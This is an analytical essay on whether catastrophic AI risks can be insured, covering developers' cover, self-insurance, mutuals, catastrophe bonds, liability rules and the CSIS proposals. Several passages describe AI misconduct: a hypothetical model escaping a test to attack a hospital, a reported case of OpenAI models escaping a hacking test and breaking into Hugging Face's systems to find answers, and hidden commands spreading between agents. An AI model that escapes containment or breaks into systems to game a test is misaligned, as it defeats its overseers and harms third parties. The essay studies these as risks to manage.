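The best public information on OpenAI's insurance is second-hand and more than a year old. In October 2025, Insurance Journal carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that OpenAI, with help from the broker Aon, had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper the figure was significantly lower. Everyone it spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits against OpenAI. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

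OpenAI's cover, at most $300 million, was no more than 0.5% of the $60 billion that, according to Semafor, it had raised from investors by then. It had considered setting investors' money aside to pay claims and discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover model providers.

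OpenAI hasn't given more detail since. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI said it hadn't decided when to list, and it doesn't seem to have released a public version of the filing.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, Anthropic concedes that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic adds that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).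 It also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits over undisclosed dangers, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays the danger down. The warning is better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, because the company knows what its policies cover and had little reason to make them sound worse than they are. The head of cyber at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal", according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*.

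Insurance didn't pay the full amount of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025, Sellers reports from the S-1. The Financial Times reported at the time that Anthropic was paying partly with its own money. The settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover.

The S-1 also mentions the rising cost of directors and officers insurance. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the insurers who sell it could lose money if the company exaggerates its safety and the share price falls when the truth comes out. They therefore have reason to check what Anthropic tells investors, but much less reason to check how it trains its models.

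### Why a rich developer can do without an insurer

The vendor buys insurance because a $5 million claim would destroy it. A frontier developer can survive claims far larger than that. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, out of $141 billion raised. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its stock market listing on 19 November raised another $81 billion, although the S-1 shows that existing shareholders also planned to sell shares in the offering and would keep the proceeds from those sales. Anthropic also has about $800 billion in computing commitments, so not all of its cash is spare.

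To make a profit, an insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of a $500 million loss, its expected loss is $5 million a year, and an insurer might charge $8 million to cover it. A company with $131 billion in cash can save the extra $3 million by taking the risk itself, since even the full loss would cost it only 0.4% of that cash.

A frontier developer can insure itself by keeping money to cover its own losses or by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. A captive is more formal, because an insurance regulator checks that it can pay. But if the captive's staff refuse to cover a risky model, the executives who want to release it can overrule or replace them. Reinsurance changes this somewhat, because the reinsurer is an outside company with money at stake and may ask to inspect.

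Self-insurance avoids moral hazard for losses that the developer can afford, because the company pays the whole cost itself.

For larger losses, even a frontier developer is judgment-proof. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by one in 10,000, it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. A developer that could lose at most $131 billion saves only $13.1 million of that in expected liability, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million on the precaution, even though society would gain from it. This calculation understates the incentive a little, because shareholders would also lose the value of the business. But the gap between the developer's savings and the harm prevented is still very large, and a self-insured developer has no outsider with money at stake who might notice it.

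Developers can still choose to let outsiders examine their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) compares them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside banks. Such evaluators could learn far more than an underwriter with a questionnaire. But they don't lose money if they miss a danger, and the developer can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

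Developers sometimes slow down without pressure from insurers. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and he didn't mention insurance as a reason. Reputation, staff, regulators and the founders' own beliefs probably all influence such decisions more than insurance does now.

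### Trout's proposal for a narrow mandate

If developers won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, a government could require them to. Trout suggests a mandate that would cover catastrophic risks but not routine failures, and would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual. It would also bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them, because a developer could otherwise meet the mandate by moving money between its own accounts.

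His framework predicts that insurers add the most where catastrophes harm outsiders, which supports leaving routine failures out of the coverage. Doing so also avoids replacing a rich developer's own money with an insurer's where the developer was already careful.

A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other. If five of them shared losses between $5 billion and $15 billion equally, and each paid the first $5 billion of its own losses, a $15 billion accident at one company would cost each of the other four $2 billion. They would want to know how their rivals test models, and would employ the people best able to understand those tests. The $5 billion retention would keep the careless company's own money at stake.

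Under a mandate, a developer couldn't legally operate without cover, so an insurer could also stop a release by refusing to provide it. A premium of $100 million a year, by contrast, would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is too little to change how it trains a model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that delaying a model for safety tests may hurt its competitive position. A rule that bound only the most careful company would increase that risk, while a mandate on every developer would treat them alike.

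The hardest objection is that the cover may not exist. Kalinich and Anthropic both doubt that insurers have the capacity to provide it, and a government can't create that capacity by ordering companies to buy insurance. Trout's supporters could answer that the policy limit needn't match the harm, because an insurer with $10 billion at stake would inspect very carefully even if an accident would cost $1 trillion. That seems right, but the policy would cover only 1% of the victims' losses.

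Rivals may also refuse to show each other how their models work, and competition law might stop them from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A mutual could reduce both problems by hiring independent inspectors who report only a premium or a refusal to insure. The small number of members is a harder problem, because a mutual with five members, most of them with similar technology, can't spread risk as a car insurer does. The members might also agree to lenient inspections, since a strict inspection of one would set the standard for all.

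An insurer that can stop a release acts as a private regulator and answers to its owners. Amodei would give this power to the state instead. Ortutay reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run mandatory tests, and wants a power to block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. Inspection could then begin without waiting for an insurance market to grow. The record of cyber insurance is a reason not to wait, because according to CSIS that market never developed the means of checking that underwriters needed to control risk as well as price it.

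Government inspection also has weaknesses. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. An insurer with its own capital at stake would be harder to satisfy than an evaluator who hopes for repeat business. A mandate could combine the two by entitling insurers to read the evaluators' reports, so that insurers would not have to build a second inspection service.

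### Liability law sets how much there is to insure

A mandate for liability insurance would achieve little if developers rarely owed damages. The law determines how much an insurer can lose, and therefore how much it cares about a developer's safety.

This table uses the earlier example of a hospital attacked by a model that escaped during a test, with the attack costing the hospital $30 million. The chances of winning are invented, but they show how strongly the legal rule affects the insurer.

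| Legal rule | Hospital's chance of winning | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Following federal safety rules protects the developer | 0% | $0 |
| The hospital must prove that the developer was careless | 30% | $9 million |
| The developer is liable for what its model did, careless or not | 90% | $27 million |

In the first case, a liability insurer has no reason to inspect the test environment. In the third case, the insurer could lose three times as much as in the second, and it gains less from disputing whether the developer followed normal practice.

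Anthropic has argued against the first rule. Its June 2026 policy framework said that compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law (Anthropic, 2026). When the draft bill leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the text preserved the role of state common law on liability and that the bill's risk threshold didn't absolve companies. Parekh reports that Amodei also argued in his November essay that regulation and product liability should work together. In the trade press article *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Sellers (2026) suggested that Anthropic's view of liability might matter more to insurers than the training delay.

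This position has some value, because a legal shield would remove most of liability insurers' potential losses. But it mainly keeps the law as it is. The hospital would still have to show what went wrong inside a company whose records it has never seen, and in many states it would have to prove negligence in a field with few settled standards.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits the escaped model well, but it may not fit a criminal's use of a model to write malware, since a person intended that harm. A false refund rule might count as an unintended action, but the terms the airline and vendor had signed would still bind them. The draft is a long way from becoming law, and most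 of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Broader liability would make developers want more cover, but it could also make insurers less willing to sell it. An insurer facing larger claims with no past data may exclude the risk rather than hire an inspector. A rich developer could then self-insure more. Stricter liability would still improve the developer's incentives up to the limit of what it can pay, but it wouldn't bring in an outside inspector without a mandate.

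### What a buyer can ask of a developer

A buyer that wants to influence a frontier developer will usually do better to ask the developer directly for what it wants than to rely on its vendor's insurance. It first needs a contract with the developer. The airline could open its own account for the model and have the vendor build the agent on it. That would give the airline its own rights against the developer, but it would have to accept the developer's terms, and the vendor could more easily blame the model when something went wrong.

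| Request | How it would help the airline | Who could probably get it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact losses that the indemnity covers | Shows whether false answers are among them | Any customer |
| Notice before a model changes, and time on the old version | The vendor can test the agent before passengers use it | Many business customers |
| Prompt notice of serious faults found elsewhere | The airline can restrict the agent early | Large customers |
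| A summary of outside evaluators' findings | Gives some evidence about the model itself | Large customers, or all if the developer publishes it |
| A higher liability cap for model faults | Makes the developer pay for more of the harm | Very large customers and governments |
| The name of any outside insurer, and what it inspected | Shows whether anyone else has money at stake | Very large customers and governments |

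Asking a developer for a certificate of insurance, as the airline would ask its vendor, would achieve very little because the developer can pay a $15 million claim from cash. The buyer should instead use its bargaining power to negotiate the liability cap, which determines whether the developer owes the money.

The airline's bargaining power depends on how much it spends and how easily it could leave. A customer that pays $150,000 a year provides about 0.0002% of Anthropic's revenue. A government department, a large bank or a cloud company that resells the model has much more bargaining power, especially before it signs a long contract. Smaller buyers can also act together. Twenty airlines that adopted the same terms for model changes and fault reports would be harder to ignore than one, though they should take advice on competition law first. Building the agent to run on either of two developers'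 models also makes a threat to leave credible.

Even a small buyer can tell a developer why it lost a sale. An airline that picks one model over another because its developer allows outside evaluators, or gives notice of changes, can email the other developer to say so. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic's example spreads, but he writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that he has sometimes seen something similar with customers.

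## Why catastrophic AI losses are largely uninsurable and what could stand in for insurance

Buyers with bargaining power can get notice of model changes, but they can't ensure there is enough money to pay for a disaster that hits thousands of companies at once. Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes with losses below about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

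### Testing three disasters for insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published a set of criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condense them into six tests:

- The loss is accidental.
- The insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how large it would be.
- Losses are independent, so one claim doesn't make others more likely.
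- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Some premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the customer.
- The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose or become much more careless once insured.

Leung and colleagues rate hallucination, where an agent occasionally gives a false answer, as passing all six of these tests. But they assume that each company's AI makes mistakes independently, which isn't true if the mistakes come from a fault in a shared model.

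The table applies the tests to three larger events. The answers for the model update follow Leung and colleagues.

| Test | Faulty model update hits thousands of firms | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Yes | For the victims, yes | Depends on the cause |
| Possible to estimate | Partly | Poorly | No |
| Independent losses | No | No | No |
| Limited in size | No | No | No |
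| Affordable premium | No | Only for a small part of the loss | No meaningful price |
| Little moral hazard | Yes, because vendors don't control the model | Doubtful, because insured victims can attract extortion | No, because the insurer never pays |

CSIS cites a Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI as a whole failed three of nine criteria, struggled with five and passed one. CSIS says the failures include the size of the largest loss and insurers' lack of information, but is inconsistent about the third.

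In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it a week later. If a similar update made AI agents agree with every customer who claimed to be owed a refund, the airlines, hotels and shops using the model would all start promising money on the same day. A hurricane also causes many claims at once, but it has an obvious outside cause and a measurable strength, and an insurer can balance storms in Florida against earthquakes in Japan. Insurers have no comparable measure of strength for a model fault, and they can't balance it against risks in other regions because it isn't confined to one.

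Trout lists a 2015 scenario in which a cyberattack on the US power grid costs the economy $1,024 billion over five years. Studies put insurers' payouts after a US cyber catastrophe much lower, at $24 billion in 2019 and $30 billion in 2023. The scenarios differ, but the gap suggests that insurance would cover only a small part of the loss.

Insurers may also refuse to pay if a foreign state is responsible. The drug company Merck's insurers refused to cover about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya malware, citing an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. AI makes such disputes harder. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test's answers. No state or criminal had ordered the attack, so a war exclusion might not apply.

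If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, and no insurer, court or bank would be left to settle it. An insurer could sell a $10 trillion extinction policy for $1 and never lose money on it. The premium would therefore not reflect the risk, and the insurer would have no financial reason to reduce it.

Trout and colleagues accept this, but think that insuring lesser disasters with similar causes could help. For example, better containment during testing might prevent both a $30 million attack on a hospital and the escape of a model that nobody can shut down. An insurer that has to pay the hospital would want it. But if the containment cost $200 million a year and saved only $20 million in claims, the insurer wouldn't ask for it. Some paths to extinction may also have no smaller version that an insurer would pay for.

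Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If the escaped model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm was $1 billion. The developer would owe that much on top of the hospital's $30 million. This would make developers pay for risks that no victim could sue over afterwards. But a court would have to estimate that 1 in 10,000 figure, which experts disagree about, and large punitive damages make liability harder to insure.

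### Why selling more policies doesn't help

An insurer normally becomes safer by selling more policies, because good and bad luck cancel out. Correlation weakens this effect.

Suppose an insurer sells n equal policies. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss on each policy, which measures how far the loss typically differs from its average. Let r be the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

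The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The policies' own variances add up to ns². There are also n(n − 1) ways to pair one policy with another, counting both orders, and each adds rs² to the variance of the total. Dividing the total loss by n gives the average loss, and divides the variance by n²:

Variance of the average loss = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Standard deviation of the average loss = s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

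| Number of policies | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.44s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.33s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.32s |
| 10,000 | 0.01s | 0.32s |

With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation cannot fall below s√0.1, or about 0.32s. A thousand such policies spread risk about as well as ten unrelated ones, and selling another 9,000 makes almost no difference.

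A correlation as low as 0.1 between vendors' claims can come from a very rare disaster that hits all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 vendors each hold a $5 million policy, and each has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $50 million a year. Suppose also that part of this risk comes from a shared model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that triggers every policy. If all other claims are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.1.

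In a normal year the insurer pays about nine claims, or $45 million. In the year of the fault it pays $5 billion, 100 times its expected annual payout. It could sell these policies for decades without seeing any sign of this risk in its claims.

### How much AI vendors have in common

Nobody knows the real correlation between AI policies, but it probably isn't zero, because many vendors share the same model providers. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure Trout and colleagues take from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. If the 1,000 vendors matched that pattern, each provider would supply about 270 of them on average. A fault in one provider's models could then lead to $1.35 billion of claims.

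This is close to the worst case for a single provider, because each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and providers patch flaws quickly. But a backup works much better against an outage than against false answers. The airline's vendor will notice at once if the model stops responding and can switch to the backup, but it may take weeks to notice that the model has started giving false refund rules.

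Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, and an insurer can't remove the shared risk by balancing its customers across them. One type of attack may work on every provider's models, and researchers have already demonstrated hidden commands that spread from agent to agent. Vendors also share legal risk, because a single appeal ruling could make thousands of them liable for something they thought was safe. Unexpected legal changes helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

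Insurers could at least record which model, cloud company and software tools each policyholder depends on. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically. Even with such records, an insurer would have to guess how strongly extreme losses cluster. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper that applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, finds that the statistical tools are mature but no loss data exist to estimate this clustering. It suggests borrowing data from cloud outages, faults in widely used software and bad model releases. Cloud outages are a reasonable guide to what happens when a model goes offline, but a poor one when it keeps running and gives believable wrong answers.

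### The price of a $100 billion layer

Insurers divide large risks into layers. Suppose one layer covers the part of an AI disaster's cost between $50 billion and $150 billion, and the chance of a full payout is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million a year.

Somebody also has to keep $100 billion available. If the investors who put that money at risk want 8% a year more than they would earn on safe assets, this costs $8 billion a year, 80 times the expected loss.

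The insurer needs a yearly premium of at least pL + cK, where p is the yearly chance of a full loss, L is the size of the layer, K is the capital behind it and c is the yearly cost of capital. Here that comes to $8.1 billion, about 12% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Such a premium would give developers only a weak reason to be safer. Halving the chance of disaster would cut the premium by $50 million. In theory this is the right reward, because it equals the fall in expected losses, but it is only 0.6% of the premium. If the insurer raised its estimate of the cost of capital from 8% to 9%, the premium would rise by $1 billion and obscure the discount.

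Insurers usually reduce the capital charge by using the same money to back several unrelated risks. If $100 billion could back ten such layers, each layer's premium would need to cover the charge on only $10 billion of capital, and would fall to $900 million. This works poorly for an AI catastrophe, which could also destroy the value of the investments behind the policy. Trout and colleagues report that AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched.

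The little evidence on prices also suggests that catastrophic AI losses are largely uninsurable. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, compared with the usual 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. Trout expects that no insurer would offer coverage much above $500 million.

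### Heavy tails and disputed probabilities

The $100 billion example assumes that everyone knows the probability. For AI catastrophes nobody does, and past losses may be misleading.

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if rare, enormous losses make up a large part of the expected total. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Size of disaster | Chance each year | Expected yearly loss |
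|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |

A century of records would probably include disasters of $1 billion and $10 billion but neither of the larger sizes, so an insurer that relied on those records would miss half of the expected loss. Its estimate would also depend on the largest disaster it considered possible. Including a $10 trillion disaster with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would raise the estimate by another $100 million.

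Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are starting to follow this pattern. AIUC calculates that incidents relative to AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over a similar period, the worst incidents went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The data are noisy and cover only a few years, but they show how an insurer could receive fewer claims per customer while its largest possible loss grew.

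Disagreement about the probability of a disaster can prevent a sale even if both sides have the money. For the $100 billion layer, an insurer that puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 expects to lose $1 billion a year, while a developer that puts it at 1 in 10,000 thinks the cover is worth about $10 million a year. Waiting won't settle the disagreement, because even if the insurer is right, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without a disaster.

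### Catastrophes that insurers have priced

According to CSIS, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI will be as hard to insure as many people fear. Ordinary policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument is good for ordinary claims, but the best evidence on catastrophes is in an appendix to Trout's paper, which reviews how insurers handled four kinds.

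The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but exclusions and low limits helped keep US cyber insurance profitable that year. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, much as a bad model update might disable AI agents. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

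Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income did not. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Insurers with silent AI cover could make the same mistake.

A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a nuclear reactor's operation. A US government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, a rate 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

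Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers can handle dangers they know about even when they can't measure them exactly, but do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. This is encouraging for AI because insurers have heard plenty of warnings about shared models and escaped models.

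But insurers can recognise a danger and estimate it well, and losses can still arrive together and exceed all the available capital. Even in the nuclear case, which is the most impressive, insurers judged the frequency of accidents correctly but have always kept their limits low, and the maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation. Nuclear insurers could also learn faster than AI insurers can. A fleet of 100 reactors would suffer core damage every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's, so experience could show which was right. AI has only a few frontier developers, and they replace their models within months, so its insurers have less experience to learn from.

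### An industry mutual

The best precedent for a mutual insurer of frontier AI developers comes from the US nuclear industry after the accident at Three Mile Island. Plant operators realised that they had large uninsured risks and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, accredits operators and collects incident reports. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums to plants that do well. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply, though government inspectors also contributed.

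A mutual probably does more to prevent harm than any other substitute, because its members have the expertise and a reason to watch each other. But nuclear operators first wanted mutual insurance for their own losses. A meltdown destroys the owner's expensive plant, which gives the owner a strong reason to prevent one. An escaped AI model could shut down hospitals without damaging the developer's data centres. An AI mutual would therefore depend much more on courts or legislators making developers pay for harm to others.

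The mutual would also spread the risk badly. If its five members' losses were unrelated, sharing them would cut the standard deviation of each member's loss from s to 0.45s. If the correlation were 0.5, because the members use similar methods, sharing would cut it only to 0.77s, leaving most of the financial risk in place. The mutual could, however, demand better safety from all five members.

Trout suggests that if developers refuse to cooperate, the government should threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which would force insurers to offer the cover together. He expects such an association to charge much more than a mutual and do somewhat less to prevent losses.

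### The pooled nuclear scheme

Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage for public harm from nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government acts as a backstop.

The industry's layer is cheap because reactor owners pay only after an accident, whichever reactor caused it. With about 100 reactors, they would owe around $130 million for each, or $13 billion in total. If investors had to set aside that $13 billion in advance and required an 8% annual return, the layer would cost more than $1 billion a year even without an accident.

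The scheme also helps to prevent accidents. The operator's insurance covers whichever company is found liable, including a supplier, so insurers gain less from arguing over who was responsible. Insurers inspect each site and charge weaker ones more, and Trout reports that these surcharges match the safety regulator's findings reasonably well. Each operator also stands to lose money from its neighbours' accidents. The government's layer adds no similar incentive unless operators pay for it according to their risk.

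CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. Reactors are at known sites, one agency regulates them, and an accident happens in one place. A faulty model could cause losses in thousands of companies with no common regulator. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making frontier developers, who are few and easy to find, responsible for defined catastrophes. Vendors and buyers would then have less reason to be careful, so the developer would need a right to recover money from a vendor whose carelessness made the catastrophe worse.

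Collecting the money could be harder from AI developers than from nuclear power companies. Five frontier developers splitting a $13 billion bill would each owe $2.6 billion. A power company can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's plant, but after an AI disaster, frightened customers might leave every developer when the payment was due. A government could ask developers for guarantees in advance, but developers would then bear some of the capital cost that the scheme avoids.

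### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the place of an insurer. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a trust for three years to cover a failure at a model provider. They receive interest, and they get their money back if no such failure occurs. If one does, the trust pays insurers and the investors lose some or all of the $1 billion.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) favours catastrophe bonds because they move losses from insurers to the much larger global capital markets and guarantee that the money will be there when needed. But investors must lock up the full amount, which makes the bonds expensive. At 8%, investors in a $1 billion bond would want $80 million a year, even if its expected loss was only $1 million. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

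The bond also needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as wind speed for a hurricane bond. Leung and colleagues explain that AI has no equivalent, because a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may not match what insurers lose. For example, a bond that paid after 12 hours offline would pay nothing if a model stayed online and gave dangerous advice for a month.

These bonds mainly pay for harm rather than prevent it, because investors can't inspect a developer's test environment or make the developer delay a release. Supporters hope that the market price would at least signal danger. If investors wanted 12% to cover one developer and 9% to cover another, customers and regulators would have a reason to ask why. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Someone would still have to pay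 for proper testing before the bond went on sale.

### A government backstop

After the attacks of 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it. Banks required insurance for their loans, so construction projects stopped, and airlines couldn't fly without cover. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the government reinsures the largest terrorism losses. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombs drove reinsurers out of the London property market.

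A government can pay for a disaster much more cheaply than an insurer, because it can borrow or raise taxes afterwards and doesn't need to hold $100 billion in advance. In the earlier example, the $8 billion yearly capital charge would largely disappear. Taxpayers would bear the risk instead, at an expected cost of $100 million a year if the 1 in 1,000 estimate is right and $1 billion if the true figure is 1 in 100.

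A backstop can prevent some of the economic damage that follows a disaster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost the US a total of about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and damaged property account for only $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear, made worse when insurers withdrew coverage. If AI insurance became unavailable after an accident, buyers whose contracts required it might have to switch off working products that had nothing to do with the accident.

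A government backstop does much less to prevent the disaster itself, and may make one more likely. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard. They argue that a government would probably rescue victims and important companies anyway, so it should set its terms beforehand. It could charge developers a premium, require security measures, and give insurers summaries of its classified tests of dangerous capabilities. The prevention would come from these conditions, most of which a government could impose without offering a backstop. The best argument for combining the two is political, because developers may accept strict conditions more readily in exchange for protection.

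### The CSIS proposals

In September 2026 CSIS made four proposals for the United States, most of them meant to give insurers better information. The first combines a voluntary incident database at NIST, which Trout and colleagues also want, with a legal duty to report severe failures in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The database could prevent harm directly by letting vendors fix faults that had already hurt another vendor's customers. It would help less with pricing a 1 in 1,000 disaster, although reports of near misses would show which safeguards were failing.

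The second proposal is a working group of state insurance regulators. It would advise on how broad AI exclusions should be, identify what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. This would mainly tell buyers whether they are covered, but it could also reduce the shock after a disaster, when companies would otherwise discover they had no cover.

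The third is a federal backstop that Congress would design now and start once loss data exist. Like Price-Anderson, it would come after private insurance and an industry-funded pool. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies one, to avoid a repeat of the Merck dispute. It argues that the backstop will cost nothing if AI proves insurable, because it will never pay out. That overlooks moral hazard, since a developer that expects the government to cover its worst losses may take more risks years before any payment.

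The fourth would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards. This could do the most to prevent harm, because the verifiers would see what insurers can't. The nonprofit Fathom, which devised the idea, also funded the CSIS report. Critics warn that developers will shop for a lenient verifier. CSIS replies that the government would license the verifiers and that state bills bar their staff from holding shares in the companies they check.

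The legal benefit of passing verification matters as much as the verification itself. In Connecticut, verification will count as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go much further by presuming that a verified company isn't liable unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or deception. An honest developer whose verified model caused a disaster might then owe nothing. Its liability insurer would also have little to lose, and so little reason to look for dangers the verifier missed.

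### What a buyer can do without a payout

A buyer can't arrange any of these schemes, but it can depend less on a single model. Leung and colleagues point out that companies can do this through their contracts and technical design, without waiting for new laws or loss data. They add that a second supplier helps only if it can take over from the first.

The airline could require its vendor to run the agent on another developer's model for one day every three months. It could also keep enough trained staff to handle urgent rebookings, and set an hourly limit on total refunds that automatically stops the agent when reached. If a faulty update made the agent approve every claim, a limit of $20,000 an hour would keep the loss to $240,000 over a 12-hour night. The limit would work even if the update had bankrupted the vendor and used up its insurance.
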